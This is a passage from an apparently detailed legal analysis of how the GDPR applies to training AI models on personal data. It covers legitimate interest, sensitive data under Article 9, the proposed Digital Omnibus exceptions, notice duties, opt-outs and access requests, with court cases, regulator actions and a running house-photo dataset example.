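In the balancing test, the court followed the EDPB's opinion and gave considerable weight to Meta's safeguards. The company was using only public posts that search engines could also find. It removed direct identifiers such as names and email addresses. Users had been able to read about the plan, object to it, or make their posts private. The court conceded that people could not have expected this use when they wrote posts before Meta announced its plans in 2024, but it still found that Meta's interest prevailed.

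The court also had to decide whether Meta needed consent under the Digital Markets Act to put Facebook and Instagram posts into one training set. It held that this was not "combining" data, because Meta did not match the data of individual users. The CJEU had not yet settled the point.

The ruling is the most detailed judicial support so far for training on public posts without consent, but it came from interim proceedings, in which a court takes a quick and provisional view, and it does not bind courts elsewhere. Its necessity reasoning is also open to challenge. Asking for consent would surely have produced less data, but the CJEU had suggested asking in the tennis case, even though that would also have meant fewer names for the sponsors. The safeguards did little for people without an account who appear in other users' posts and may never have heard of the plan.

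Hamburg's regulator had begun its own urgent procedure against Meta but dropped it after the Cologne judgment. In August 2025 the Schleswig-Holstein Higher Regional Court rejected a similar application by SOMI, a Dutch foundation, because the matter was not urgent enough for interim relief. The ruling therefore adds little to the Cologne court's reasoning on the GDPR.

### How Ireland's regulator supervises the balance

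The Cologne case is unusual because a court examined the balance of interests. Most large American technology companies have their European headquarters in Ireland, so in practice Ireland's regulator reviews most of their assessments, usually in private and before a product launches.

The Data Protection Commission's *Responsible Artificial Intelligence Innovation* (2026) covers the regulator's supervision of AI from 2021 to 2025, when it dealt with companies on about 180 AI products and services. The report describes this supervision as a voluntary process, separate from formal inquiries, that lets the regulator influence a product's design before any processing starts. In an accompanying statement, the Data Protection Commission (2026) names the use of legitimate interest for AI training as one of its critical areas of focus. It says that most of its AI engagements ended with recommendations,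 and that it secured significant improvements on matters including legal basis.

*Ireland DPC prioritises AI and prepares to issue a report* (Linkomies) reports that, before the publication, a deputy commissioner said AI accounted for 25% of all the regulator's engagement with controllers, and generative AI products made up 79% of that. *Ireland's DPC reports a 'significant' increase in AI-related engagements* (Woollacott, 2026) reports that transparency featured in 72% of the supervision team's decisions. None of these figures measures how often a company's balancing test failed, and the claim of significant improvement is the regulator's assessment of its own work.

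LinkedIn, for example, told the Irish Data Protection Commission (DPC) in March 2025 that it planned to train generative AI on its European members' data. After the DPC's recommendations, LinkedIn narrowed the plan, improved its notices and added safeguards for minors, according to LexisNexis' *Irish DPC prompts LinkedIn to narrow and justify GDPR legitimate interests* (2025). The DPC did not approve the training and said it would continue to monitor it. Mason Hayes & Curran's *Headlines from the DPC's Annual Report 2024* quotes the DPC's general position that such discussions do not give any organisation "carte blanche".

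In August 2024 the regulator went further and applied to the Irish High Court for an order against X, a step that Mason Hayes & Curran call unprecedented. Earlier that year X had switched on data sharing for its AI model Grok by default and added an opt-out setting only later. Kelly and O'Shea report that X claimed a legitimate interest, while complainants argued that its privacy policy did not make clear how this applied to AI training.

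Training models on private messages appears to breach the GDPR. The Data Protection Commission's *DPC statement on AI agents* (2026), published on 4 December, discloses that several companies had planned to train models on data they would obtain from private messaging services when users connected an AI agent to their accounts. The regulator told them that such training "is not compliant with the GDPR", and they promised not to do it. One of its concerns was that the other people in a conversation are unlikely to know that an agent is reading it. The statement is not a formal decision and contains little legal reasoning, but the outcome fits the balancing test well, because someone who emails a friend has not made anything public, has no reason to expect AI training, and has no realistic chance to object.

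### Criticisms of the test

Critics complain that the test permits whatever is profitable. A commercial interest is enough for the first condition, and a developer can meet the second by arguing that better models need more data. The outcome then depends on a balancing test that the company carries out itself.

The results so far do not fully support this. The CJEU rejected legitimate interest for Meta's personalised advertising even though it was extremely profitable. The EDPB's voice-generator example fails however well the product might sell, and companies have given up training on private messages. Supporters also stress the work a proper assessment involves. CIPL (2025), a think tank whose members include many technology companies, argues that legitimate interest is often the most appropriate basis for AI training and allows "responsible and accountable innovation". It adds that the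 analysis and safeguards differ substantially between narrow and general-purpose models.

The critics' objection about timing is stronger. A company can complete its assessment and begin training without anyone's permission. One of the Irish regulator's commissioners explained in April 2026 that the regulator can check whether developers apply the balancing test correctly (Newman, 2026, *AI models must apply 'balancing test' for GDPR reviews on legal basis*). But a check after training may come too late for the people whose data was used, because removing that data from the model is difficult.

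Developers complain that regulators ask for the technically impossible. Nobody can identify every person in billions of web pages, filter out all private details, or reliably make a trained model forget one individual. The EDPB says its list of safeguards is neither exhaustive nor compulsory, and several of its recommendations apply only "where feasible". A competent developer can take most of the measures in its example of a case that passes the legitimate-interest test.

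The EDPB treats the difficulty of deleting personal data from a model as a consequence for data subjects that counts against the developer. A technical limit can therefore make training harder to justify even if the developer did nothing wrong. This seems fair to the people affected, who bear the risk whoever is to blame. However, two equally careful developers could get different results if only one works with a type of model that allows deletion.

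A more technical criticism is that robots.txt is poor evidence of what the people whose data appear on a site want. A software engineer proposed the file in 1994 so that website operators could keep crawlers away from parts of their sites, for instance to avoid overloading a server. The people whose data appear there usually can't edit it, and an operator may block crawlers for commercial reasons. In 2024 Reddit restricted access through robots.txt while it licensed its users' posts to Google and OpenAI. The restriction protected Reddit's bargaining position and is a poor guide to whether a user who had posted about her divorce, for example, objected to crawling.

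This criticism only partly undermines the EDPB's approach, which treats robots.txt as one indication of what people might expect, not as a statement of each person's wishes. The file is also practical because a scraper can read it automatically. But the criticism shows that the absence of a refusal is very weak evidence in the developer's favour. It also suggests that a licence from the website should carry little weight in the balancing test unless the site has told its users about it.

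### The proposed rule for AI

The European Commission sought to settle part of this debate in its Digital Omnibus proposal of November 2025. The proposal included a new Article 88c, which would let controllers rely on legitimate interest, where appropriate, for processing necessary to develop or operate an AI system or model. Controllers would still have to meet the balancing test and obtain consent where other laws explicitly require it.

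| Point | Present law | Commission's Article 88c |
|---|---|---|
| AI as a legitimate interest | Possible, after a case-by-case assessment | Named in the GDPR |
| Necessity and balancing | Required | Required |
| Safeguards | General duties, plus extra measures if the balance needs them | Express duties to minimise data, protect data that remain in the model and inform people better |
| Right to object | The person must give reasons relating to her situation, and the controller can refuse if it has compelling grounds | Unconditional |

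The proposal would have changed the formal rules less than either side suggested. The EDPB already accepts that developing AI can be a legitimate interest, and an unconditional right to object would be stronger than the current one.

noyb saw it as a privilege for a risky technology. Because Article 88c covered the operation of AI as well as its development, a company might find it easier to justify analysing people's data with an AI system than doing the same analysis with an ordinary database. noyb also doubted that a right to object would help people who do not know which companies hold their data. Supporters replied that the clause would give developers legal certainty and stop national authorities from reaching different conclusions, while leaving people's protections in place.

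If lawmakers name AI as an example of a legitimate interest, a judge may infer that the balance should usually favour the developer. The clause would not require that, but companies would certainly argue for it.

The member states' governments first rejected the idea, leaving Article 88c out of the Council's draft of April 2026. They then brought back a provision on AI, as Article 88bis, in the position they agreed on 21 October. Accounts conflict on whether Germany voted for that position. The Parliament can still amend or delete the article. The unconditional right to object is the safeguard most worth following through the negotiations, because without it the clause would mainly benefit developers.

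### Data already held, public tasks and research

A company that wants to train on data it already holds usually also has to pass the compatibility check in Article 6(4). For example, a photo-printing service that uses its archive of customers' pictures to train a colour-correction tool for prints is doing something close to what customers came for. Training a face-recognition system to sell to shops is far from that purpose and could have serious consequences for customers.

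Recital 50 suggests that a compatible use needs no separate legal basis. Article 6(1) contains no such exception, so a cautious controller identifies a basis for the training. If that basis is legitimate interest, the controller must carry out the balancing test as well as the compatibility check, although much of the evidence will be the same for both.

Public authorities cannot rely on legitimate interest when they perform their tasks. They may instead rely on Article 6(1)(e), which covers tasks in the public interest that have a basis in EU or national law. For example, a public hospital whose legal mandate includes research could use it to train a diagnostic model. A private company cannot use it just because its product would benefit society.

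Scientific research is not a lawful basis in itself, so a private research laboratory still needs one, which will often be legitimate interest. Under Article 5(1)(b), reusing data for research is not incompatible with the original purpose if the researchers apply the safeguards in Article 89, such as pseudonymising the data where they can. Ordinary product development would not come within these rules just because a company called it "research".

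### The balance for the house-photo dataset

The company behind the house-photo dataset can state a lawful and precise interest in selling lenders a model that estimates the value and condition of homes. Necessity is harder to show. A model for French and German homes probably has to learn from European pictures, but it does not need faces or medicines. The company may need an exact address to match a photograph with a sale price, but after that a district would probably be enough. It would also have to explain why a smaller set, or photographs from volunteers, would not work as well.

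The balance differs between exterior and interior photographs. A house front is visible from the street, and training on it has little effect on the residents if the company deletes the exact location and blurs any people, so legitimate interest could well cover it. Sellers who advertise a home expect buyers to look at the rooms, but they have less reason to expect a company to keep the pictures for years and train a lending product on them. A tenant may not have wanted the photographs online at all. If the listing site also forbids scraping, the company's case for using the interior photographs becomes weak.

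The company could strengthen its case for legitimate interest by using only listings from sites that allow scraping and tell sellers about it, discarding photographs that show personal belongings, and offering an opt-out before training. These measures would come late for the 200,000 European photographs it already has, because it should have made the assessment before collecting them. A separate assessment is needed for the people whose homes the lenders will value, because a wrong estimate could lead a lender to refuse them a loan.

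## Health, religion and other sensitive data in a training set

Article 9(1) of the GDPR prohibits processing special categories of data: data revealing someone's racial or ethnic origin, political opinions, religious or philosophical beliefs, or trade union membership; genetic data; biometric data used to identify a person uniquely; and data about health, sex life or sexual orientation. A controller that processes any of these needs one of the ten exceptions in Article 9(2) as well as a lawful basis under Article 6, so passing the balancing test is not enough.

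None of the ten exceptions resembles legitimate interest. A developer with a good case for using a million posts from a gardening forum may therefore still break the law by including the few in which members discuss their depression. Article 10 covers criminal convictions separately and generally allows their processing only under official control or where a law authorises it.

### Exceptions a training project might use

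Most of the exceptions cover matters unrelated to training a model, such as employment law, medical treatment, legal claims and the membership records of churches and unions. Three others are more likely to apply.

Volunteers can give explicit consent to the use of their own sensitive data, subject to the usual limits on consent. But a woman who donates a recording in which she describes her father's dementia cannot consent for him.

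The second exception covers data that the person has "manifestly made public". The CJEU reads it narrowly, which limits its use for web scraping. In *Meta v Bundeskartellamt* (2023), a case about Facebook's tracking of its users on other websites and apps, the court required a clear act by which the person meant to open the data to the general public. Visiting a dating site does not meet this test, and pressing a "Like" button meets it only if the user had knowingly chosen settings that show it to an unlimited number of people. *Schrems v Meta* (2024) concerned the privacy campaigner Max Schrems, who had mentioned his sexual orientation at a public panel discussion. The CJEU held that this did not allow Meta to collect other data about his orientation from elsewhere and use them for advertising.

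A man who blogs under his own name about living with HIV has probably made that fact public. But a developer who scrapes the same fact from a comment under someone else's post cannot tell whether the man wrote it, or whether he expected only friends to see it. The exception for data that people have made public themselves has to be checked for each person and each fact, which nobody can do for ten million pages.

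The research exception in Article 9(2)(j) requires an EU or national law that permits the processing and protects the people concerned. In Germany, Section 27 of the Federal Data Protection Act allows researchers to use sensitive data without consent if the research requires it and the researcher's interests substantially outweigh those of the people the data describes. This is harder to meet than the ordinary legitimate-interests test, which a developer fails only if those people's interests override its own. Other countries set other conditions, so a project that collects medical scans in five member states may have to satisfy five laws.

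### How ordinary data become sensitive

Data can fall under Article 9 without explicitly stating anything sensitive. In *OT* (2022), a Lithuanian law required the head of a publicly funded organisation to declare his private interests, and an ethics commission published such declarations online. The declarations included the name of the person's spouse or partner, from which readers could deduce the sexual orientation of both people. The CJEU held that data which reveal a sensitive fact indirectly, through comparison or deduction, belong to the special categories.

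Data can count as sensitive even when the sensitive information deduced from it is uncertain. In *Lindenapotheke* (2024), a German pharmacist sold medicines through Amazon. The CJEU held that the customers' orders were health data, even though the medicines needed no prescription and a customer might have been buying for someone else. It was enough that the medicine was probably for the customer.

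In *Meta v Bundeskartellamt* the CJEU added that Article 9 applies whether or not the revealed information is correct, and whether or not the controller meant to obtain it. A developer therefore can't avoid Article 9 by arguing that it only wanted the text to teach a model grammar.

Under the same judgment, if a controller collects sensitive and ordinary data together and cannot separate them at the time of collection, the prohibition covers the whole set as soon as it contains one sensitive item, unless an exception applies. This rule is the greatest threat to web-scale datasets because, taken literally, one post about an illness could make it unlawful to collect an entire forum. A builder can argue that its items are separable because it can delete one post or photograph without touching the others. That argument is fair if its filters run during the download, but weaker if it copies everything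 first and filters later, because the CJEU referred to the time of collection.

The CJEU has not said how probable or how easy a deduction must be before it makes data sensitive. A surname may suggest ethnic origin, a shopping list may suggest pregnancy, and most portraits show skin colour. If every possible deduction counted, little personal data would fall outside the sensitive categories. Until the court sets a limit, developers have to judge which inferences someone could realistically draw from their training data.

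### Faces, medicines and religious objects

Under Recital 51 of the GDPR, a photograph is biometric data only when someone processes it by specific technical means that allow the unique identification or authentication of a person. Clearview's mathematical templates of faces are biometric data because the company uses them to find the same person in other pictures, but a street scene that includes a pedestrian is not. Software that locates faces so that a dataset builder can blur them does not compare one person with another, so it should not trigger Article 9's rules on biometric data.

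A picture can still reveal a different sensitive fact, such as a disability. In *Guidelines 3/2019 on processing of personal data through video devices* (2020), the EDPB took the view that footage of someone who wears glasses or uses a wheelchair is not in itself sensitive, but becomes so if the controller processes it to deduce something about the person's health. This distinction is sensible for camera operators, but it predates the judgments in *OT* and *Meta v Bundeskartellamt* and fits badly with the holding that the controller's aim does not matter. The court may therefore have overtaken the guidance, which makes it risky for a builder to rely on.

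Experiments on inferring traits from images have shown how much a photo of a room can reveal, but the photo is legally sensitive only if it reveals something about an identifiable resident. For medicines, this depends on which ones are visible. Plasters and paracetamol are in almost every bathroom and reveal very little, but a legible box of insulin at a known address shows that someone there probably has diabetes. If four people live at the address, the photo does not show which of them is ill. *Lindenapotheke* suggests that this doubt would not help the builder of the training set much, since the court treated customers' orders as health data even though the pharmacist could not be sure who would take the medicine.

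Religious objects are harder to interpret. A crucifix in a Bavarian farmhouse may have come with the house, while a prayer rug beside a shelf of religious books is stronger evidence of the residents' beliefs. A wrong guess about the residents would still fall under the prohibition, provided that the picture does point to a belief. The front of a house can also reveal sensitive information, since a mezuzah (the small case that many Jewish families fix to the doorpost), a party's election poster in a window or a wheelchair ramp can be visible from the street.

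### Sensitive data that nobody meant to collect

A large scrape will pick up sensitive data however carefully the developer chooses its sources, and the exceptions in Article 9 will rarely cover that data. If Article 9 applied in full, it would be very hard to scrape the open web lawfully. The EDPB proposes a solution in its draft guidelines on scraping, starting from a court judgment about search engines.

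In *GC and Others* (2019), four people had asked Google to remove links from the results for their names. One link led to an article that identified someone as a public relations officer of the Church of Scientology, another to reports of a conviction for sexual assaults on children. A search engine indexes millions of such pages and cannot obtain consent for each. The CJEU held that Article 9's ban on processing sensitive data still applies to search engines, but binds the operator only "within the framework of his responsibilities, powers and capabilities". In practice, the operator has to examine a link when the person concerned asks, but need not check every page before indexing it.

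The EDPB considers that this reasoning "can be relevant" to scraping for AI training, because a scraper also often cannot tell whether a page contains sensitive data until it has copied it. The developer must show that four conditions hold in its own case:

- Its processing has relevant similarities with that of a search engine.
- It processes sensitive data only incidentally and residually. The EDPB defines this as processing that the controller does not intend, but which happens to some extent despite measures to prevent it.
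- It is difficult or impossible to assess whether, and how far, the material includes sensitive data, and so to prevent their collection.
- It takes measures, within its responsibilities, powers and capabilities, to stop sensitive data from spreading.

The measures apply throughout the model's life. Before collection, the developer sets criteria, filters and site exclusions to keep out sensitive data. Afterwards, it deletes any sensitive data immediately or as soon as it finds them, including when a person's request plausibly indicates that the data are sensitive. During development, it tests how well the model resists attempts to extract training data, and it filters the outputs. Once the model is in use, the company that runs it must keep monitoring the outputs and tighten the filters if sensitive data get through. The EDPB also wants regular checks that these measures work. Developers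 who rely on the comparison with search engines would therefore have much heavier duties than a search engine, which can largely wait for complaints.

#### Whether a developer still needs an exception

Law firms read the draft differently. Slaughter and May take it to mean that residual processing is not necessarily unlawful without an Article 9 exception. Alston Privacy reads it as prohibiting even incidental processing, though a controller may be able to justify the processing through *GC and Others*. Sidley's *What Do the European Data Protection Board's Web Scraping Guidelines Mean for* (2026) combines the two readings: the controller needs an exception, but the processing is "not automatically unlawful" if all four conditions hold.

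The draft's wording explains the confusion. In the executive summary, the EDPB writes that "a derogation in Article 9(2) GDPR is required" for scraping that entails the processing of sensitive data. In the body, it requires one for "the intended scraping of such data", which narrows the rule to deliberate scraping. On residual data, it writes that "it will be unlawful for controllers to scrape such personal data" if EU law does not justify it, but adds in brackets "subject to the considerations made below", meaning the four conditions. If a developer meets them, the prohibition applies "only within this framework of his responsibilities, powers and capabilities".

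Slaughter and May's reading fits the body of the draft best, because meeting the four conditions would not help a developer that still needed an exception. But the EDPB warns that the judgment "should not be seen as a general exemption", and a developer that fails one condition remains subject to the full prohibition. The final version should bring the summary into line with the body.

#### Why a developer is not a search engine

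The comparison between a search engine and a model developer has weaknesses. A search engine links to pages that other people publish, and someone who objects can search for her name, find the link and ask Google to remove it. She usually can't find out whether a developer has trained on the page, and removing what a model has learned is far harder than deleting a link. The CJEU was also protecting the public's freedom to find information, an interest that a company training a commercial model can claim less directly.

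A developer can argue that collecting training data is much like collecting pages for a search engine. Developers and search engine operators both use crawlers to copy pages in bulk, and they can't review every page beforehand. Without similar treatment, developers would face a prohibition that nobody running a large crawl could comply with, a result the CJEU avoided for search engines.

The CJEU has not ruled on training data, and the EDPB does not explain which similarities are "relevant". The EDPB's discussion of sensitive data also does not address the rule on mixed datasets from *Meta v Bundeskartellamt*, which is more recent than *GC and Others*. One can reconcile the two judgments, since Meta deliberately tracked known users and linked the results to their accounts, while a scraper may have no interest in who anyone is. In the 2025 dispute over Meta's AI training, the Cologne Higher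 Regional Court also drew on *GC and Others*. It reasoned provisionally that the prohibition on processing sensitive data about third parties in users' posts takes effect only once the person concerned asks for removal. This favours the developer more than the EDPB's draft does.

The third condition may also become harder to meet. A language model can now flag a mention of cancer in a forum post or photograph for a fraction of a cent. The EDPB expects developers to keep up with the available techniques, and as these improve, the claim that nobody could have known what was in the data becomes less convincing.

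### The proposed exception for AI

In the Digital Omnibus, the European Commission proposed adding Article 9(2)(k), an exception to the GDPR's ban on processing sensitive data, for developing and operating AI. The Council of the EU's *Presidency discussion note on GDPR* (2026) explains that the exception would apply only where the controller does not aim to process sensitive data but some remains, and that a new Article 9(5) would add safeguards.

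The governments in the Council kept the exception for sensitive data in their October negotiating position. KIberblick's *Daten-Omnibus* (2026) reports that, under this position, training material may contain sensitive data only incidentally and as a residue. A company that finds such data must delete it or, if that is technically impossible, keep it out of the model's outputs and away from third parties. The Commission's text would excuse a company from deletion if removing the data took disproportionate effort. If KIberblick's summary is exact, the governments have made the exception narrower. Retraining a large model to remove one person's diagnosis is possible but extremely expensive, so a company could refuse to do it under the Commission's wording but might not be able to refuse under the Council's.

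| | EDPB's draft guidelines | Commission's proposal | Council's position |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legal status | Interpretation of the present law, open to change | Bill | Negotiating position |
| Similarity to a search engine | Required | Not required | Not mentioned in KIberblick's account |
| Sensitive data found in the set | Delete at once | Delete, unless the effort is disproportionate | Delete, unless technically impossible |
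| Data that remain | Prevent extraction and filter outputs | Keep out of outputs and from third parties | Keep out of outputs and from third parties |

The exception would mainly give developers certainty, since they would no longer have to argue that their position resembles Google's. It would also cover the operation of AI systems, for example when a customer unexpectedly mentions an illness to a chatbot.

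In March, Latvia objected in comments collected by the Council of the EU that an exception for a single technology undermines the GDPR's technological neutrality and may fragment the law. The point has some force, and noyb makes a similar complaint about the proposed rule on legitimate interest. According to *Unpacking the EU Digital Simplification Omnibus* (2026), a set of IAPP slides, the EDPB and the EDPS wanted the exception's scope clarified in their joint opinion of February 2026, but did not reject it. The word "residual" most needs clarifying, because a thousand medical posts are a tiny share of a billion pages but still contain a thousand people's medical histories.

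### Using sensitive data to detect bias

The law on using sensitive data to test models for bias has already changed. A developer that wants to check whether its model treats ethnic minorities worse may need to know who belongs to one, but Article 9 of the GDPR generally prohibits processing data that reveals ethnic origin. The original AI Act made an exception for this in Article 10(5), but only for providers of high-risk systems, such as those that screen job applicants.

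In May 2026, the Parliament and the Council agreed to extend the AI Act's permission to process sensitive data for detecting and correcting bias to systems that are not high-risk, according to SCL's *European Parliament and Council of the EU agree Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026). The final text, the European Parliament and Council of the EU's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), is separate from the bill that would amend the GDPR. It replaces Article 10(5) of the AI Act with a new Article 4a, which covers providers and deployers (the organisations that use a system) of all AI systems and models. The Commission had wanted to lower the threshold from "strictly necessary" to "necessary", but the legislators restored the stricter wording, according to Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026).

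The regulation appeared in the Official Journal on 24 July 2026 (Cuatrecasas, *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, 2026) and entered into force on 27 July (Digital Policy Alert, *Digital Omnibus on AI Regulation*, 2026). The rules for high-risk systems do not apply until December 2027, but Recital 9 of the regulation indicates that providers should be able to use Article 4a before then to prepare for them.

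The controller may use sensitive data to correct bias only if other data, including synthetic or anonymised data, would not suffice. It must pseudonymise the sensitive data, restrict their re-use, control and document access, and not share them with any other party. It must also record why it needed them, and delete them once it has corrected the bias or the retention period has ended, whichever comes first. For systems that are not high-risk, the suspected bias must also be likely to endanger health or safety, harm fundamental rights or lead to unlawful discrimination.

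Article 4a creates an exception that the GDPR already provides for, on grounds of substantial public interest recognised in law. It does not permit training on sensitive data to make a model more capable. A hospital supplier could use patients' ethnic origin to check whether its skin-cancer detector misses more tumours on dark skin, but it would need a different exception for the medical images used to train the detector. The ban on access by others makes it doubtful that a developer could send the data to an outside auditor.

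### Medicines and crosses in the house-photo dataset

The company behind the house-photo dataset has no exception that allows it to use the European photographs that reveal a resident's health or religion. It has nobody's explicit consent, and advertising a flat is not a clear decision to make one's religion public.

The argument from *GC and Others* would help the company less than it helps the developer of a language model. The company did not set out to collect pictures of medicines, but it chose property listings as a source, and anyone familiar with listings knows that they show bathrooms and bedside tables. Software can recognise pill boxes and crosses, so the company would struggle to show that it could not assess the pictures it had. It also has little in common with a search engine, since it collects one kind of picture for one narrow product.

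The company's best course is to run such software over the interiors, delete every photograph that shows a medicine or religious object, and do the same as it downloads photographs for any future collection. It would lose little, because a model can learn the value of a bathroom from photographs with closed cabinets. Keeping the pictures after finding them would be worse than never having looked, since the company could no longer call the processing unintended. The faces are a smaller problem under Article 9, as long as the company blurs them and never runs face recognition.

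Suppose the company later suspects that its model undervalues homes in districts where many immigrants live. Article 4a lets it record the owners' ethnic origin to check only if doing so is strictly necessary. The company could first compare its estimates with sale prices, using published population statistics for each district. If that answers the question, it may not use data on the ethnic origin of individual owners.

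## Informing people and handling objections and erasure requests

A developer can have a lawful basis for training, and an exception for any sensitive data, and still break the GDPR by not telling people it has their data. It must also respond when they object, ask for a copy or want the data deleted. If the developer never asked for consent, these duties give people their only real chance to influence how their data is used.

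### What people must be told, and when

The contents and deadline of the notice depend on where the data came from, under Articles 13 and 14 of the GDPR.

| | Data from the person (Article 13) | Data from elsewhere (Article 14) |
|---|---|---|
| Typical case | A volunteer uploads photographs | A developer scrapes a forum or buys a dataset |
| Deadline | When the controller obtains the data | Within a reasonable period, at most one month, and no later than the first message to the person or the first disclosure to someone else |
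| Contents of both notices | Controller, purpose, legal basis, any legitimate interest, recipients, transfers abroad, storage period, rights, and how to complain | The same |
| Additional contents | Whether the person has to provide the data | The categories of data and their source |
| New purpose | Notice before the new use | Notice before the new use |
| Exemptions | The person already has the information | The same, plus impossibility or disproportionate effort, certain legal requirements and professional secrecy |

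The most important difference is in the exemptions. A photo-printing service that wants to train a model on its customers' pictures has to tell all of them first, even if it has ten million customers, while a company that scrapes ten million strangers' pictures from the web may not have to contact any of them.

Article 13 also covers data a company collects with its own cameras, even though the people filmed don't actively provide it. In *Storstockholms Lokaltrafik* (2025), the CJEU applied the article to body cameras worn by ticket inspectors in Stockholm. A company that sends camera cars down a street therefore can't cite disproportionate effort as a reason not to inform passers-by. It can put a short notice on the car with a link to the full one, and announce its routes. Google publishes when and where its Street View cars will drive in Luxembourg, according to the CNPD, the country's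 regulator.

For scraped data, the one-month limit seems to let a developer train on the data before publishing its notice. Ireland's regulator would probably not accept that. Woollacott reports its position that "no amount of post-processing transparency" excuses a controller from informing people before processing. This is stricter than the wording of Article 14, which allows notice after the data are obtained, even though obtaining them is already processing. But a month is only the outer limit, and a notice published after training comes too late for someone who wants to stay out of the model. A regulator can therefore fairly argue that the "reasonable period" ends before training begins.

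### When a scraper need not contact everyone

Controllers cannot contact everyone who wrote a billion pseudonymous comments, so most large scrapes depend on Article 14(5)(b), which exempts controllers from informing people when doing so is impossible or would take disproportionate effort. In its draft guidelines on scraping, the EDPB warns that controllers should not routinely rely on the exemption unless they are working on public-interest archives, research or statistics, though it accepts that there may be other cases.

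The developer has to weigh the effort of informing people against the effect on them of not knowing. It does this for the dataset as a whole, considering the number of people, the age of the data and the safeguards. The effort grows with the number of people to reach and with the age of the data, as email addresses stop working and people move, change their names or abandon their accounts.

In one EDPB example, a developer collects up to 20 years of social media and forum posts by thousands or millions of people, without direct identifiers. Contacting them all would take disproportionate effort, so the developer publishes a privacy notice instead and excludes pages that directly identify people. In a contrasting example, a developer collects two years of discussions from a closed group of 5,000 people, with their full names and email addresses, and has to inform each of them individually.

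Many projects fall between these examples. A scrape of 300,000 doctors' profiles covers sixty times as many people as the closed group, but if each profile has a work email address, the developer could email everyone in an afternoon. When a developer already has people's contact details, their number is a weak reason for not informing them.

Privacy World's *Regulating the Irreversible* (2026) criticises the EDPB for reading the exemption narrowly. The example of the old forum posts suggests that the EDPB's reading is not that narrow, because the developer qualifies without a research purpose. The article's broader criticism is harder to answer. The EDPB acknowledges that scrapers often can't know what they have collected until afterwards, yet it restates duties that assume they do. For example, a notice must list the categories of data, but a developer with a few hundred million pages can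 only estimate them from a sample.

A developer that qualifies for the exemption must still publish everything Article 14 requires. The EDPB also expects:

- a precise indication of the sources, and whether they are publicly accessible
- the characteristics of the crawler
- if a complete list of sources is impossible or would take disproportionate effort, as full a list as possible, with the types of source left out and the reasons
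- as good practice where possible, a searchable list of domains and page addresses with the dates of collection
- for a bought dataset, a recommended way to contact the company that supplied it.

A developer may object that Recital 61 of the GDPR calls only for "general information" when the developer cannot state the origin of the data because it used various sources. That is a reasonable argument against listing every page, but a crawler records the addresses it visits, so its operator can hardly claim not to know the domains. The summary required by the AI Act is not an adequate substitute for a list of domains. A list of the largest domains may cover most of the text, but someone looking for her own blog needs the small ones too.

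### Objecting before and after training

If a developer relies on legitimate interest, people can object at any time under Article 21. They must give grounds relating to their particular situation, such as hiding from a violent former partner. Simply disliking AI may not be enough. The developer must then stop using the data unless it demonstrates compelling grounds that override the person's interests, or needs the data for legal claims. While the developer assesses the objection, the person can have the data restricted under Article 18, so the developer may store it but not train on it.

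It is hard to see what compelling grounds a developer would usually have for overriding someone's rights. One person's posts make no measurable difference to a large model, so the developer can do without them. The developer's main difficulty is the cost of finding and removing the posts, which is a weak reason to refuse.

With an unconditional opt-out, people don't have to give reasons, and the developer doesn't weigh their objection against its own interests. The GDPR gives people this right for direct marketing but not for AI training. The EDPB suggests that developers offer it voluntarily and keep an opt-out list where people can identify their accounts on particular websites, even before data is collected. Reed Smith's *EDPB web scraping guidelines for AI* (2026) describes opt-outs that work before collection as good practice. Such opt-outs can also help the developer in the balancing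 test.

If a person objects before collection, their data stay out of the dataset altogether. Between collection and training, the developer can still delete the data from the dataset. After training, the developer can leave the data out of the next model, but the EDPB accepts that nobody can easily delete them from the existing one. For most people, a clumsy opt-out form that opens a month before training is therefore more useful than a generous one that opens a week after.

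The developer also has to keep a record of objections, because otherwise the next crawl will collect a deleted blog again. This opt-out list holds data about people who wanted the developer to have none, so it should contain only what the crawler needs to skip their sites, such as a blog's address.

### How large developers have run opt-outs

Meta gave its European users about six weeks between the first notifications, in mid-April 2025, and the start of training, and it promised to honour objections. Its 2024 plan had made it harder to object, according to noyb, which complained that people had to log in even to see the objection page. Ireland's regulator obtained improvements to the notices, the notice period and the objection form before the 2025 launch. Meta's report on the safeguards was due in October 2025, according to LexisNexis' *Irish DPC secures GDPR safeguards for Meta's EU/EEA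 LLM training* (2025).

LinkedIn also gave about six weeks' notice, from 18 September to 3 November 2025. The training setting was on by default, and switching it off later did not affect training already done.

X is the clearest example of a company offering an opt-out too late. An Irish High Court judge noted in August 2024 that X had begun using Europeans' posts for training on 7 May but had offered an opt-out only from 16 July, ten weeks later, and not to everyone at first. Ireland's Data Protection Commission opened a formal inquiry into X's training of generative AI in 2025, according to its *Annual Report 2025*.

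According to Woollacott, the Irish regulator told companies in its September 2026 report on AI supervision not to rely on notices that are hard to find, do not address users, or are attached to features people never use. Some companies had limited what they told people for reasons they considered legitimate. The regulator gives the example of fraud detection, where criminals might evade a system if they learned that it existed or how it worked. That may justify keeping the system's methods secret, but it is a much weaker reason for not telling ordinary customers that a company trains on their data.

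On 4 December, the Data Protection Commission (DPC) returned to opt-outs in its *DPC statement on AI agents, other personalized intelligence tools* (2026), reminding people of their "right to opt-out of AI model training" and encouraging them to study companies' policies. The right as described there is broader than the wording of Article 21, under which people must give reasons for objecting. The DPC is unlikely to be sympathetic to a company that rejects an objection because the reasons are weak.

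### Finding one person in a dataset

Under Article 15, anyone can ask whether a developer has data about them, get a copy, and learn the purpose, the recipients and any available information about the source. The developer must normally answer within a month, and the first copy is free. A developer can find someone in a customer database with one search, but a folder of 50 million unlabelled images has no names to search for.

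Text is easier to search, but a name alone is a poor search term. If Anna Müller asks for her data and the developer sends her every page that mentions an Anna Müller, it discloses the personal data of many other women with the same name. A username, a page address or a distinctive sentence from a post works much better, and searching for the sentence also finds copies of the post on other sites.

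For images, the person can supply the address of the page or a copy of the picture. Software can then find the same picture in the dataset, even if someone has resized it. Face recognition would find more, including photographs the person has never seen, but the developer would have to compute a template of every face in the collection. A developer can reasonably refuse to do that, because it would create biometric data about everyone to help one person.

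Under Article 11, a developer whose purpose does not require it to identify people need not collect extra information just to comply with the GDPR. If it can show that it cannot identify the person making a request, the rights in Articles 15 to 20, including access, correction and erasure, do not apply unless she provides information that lets it identify her. Recital 57 adds that the developer should not refuse such information. The right to object, in Article 21, still applies, though the developer has to know which data the objection concerns.

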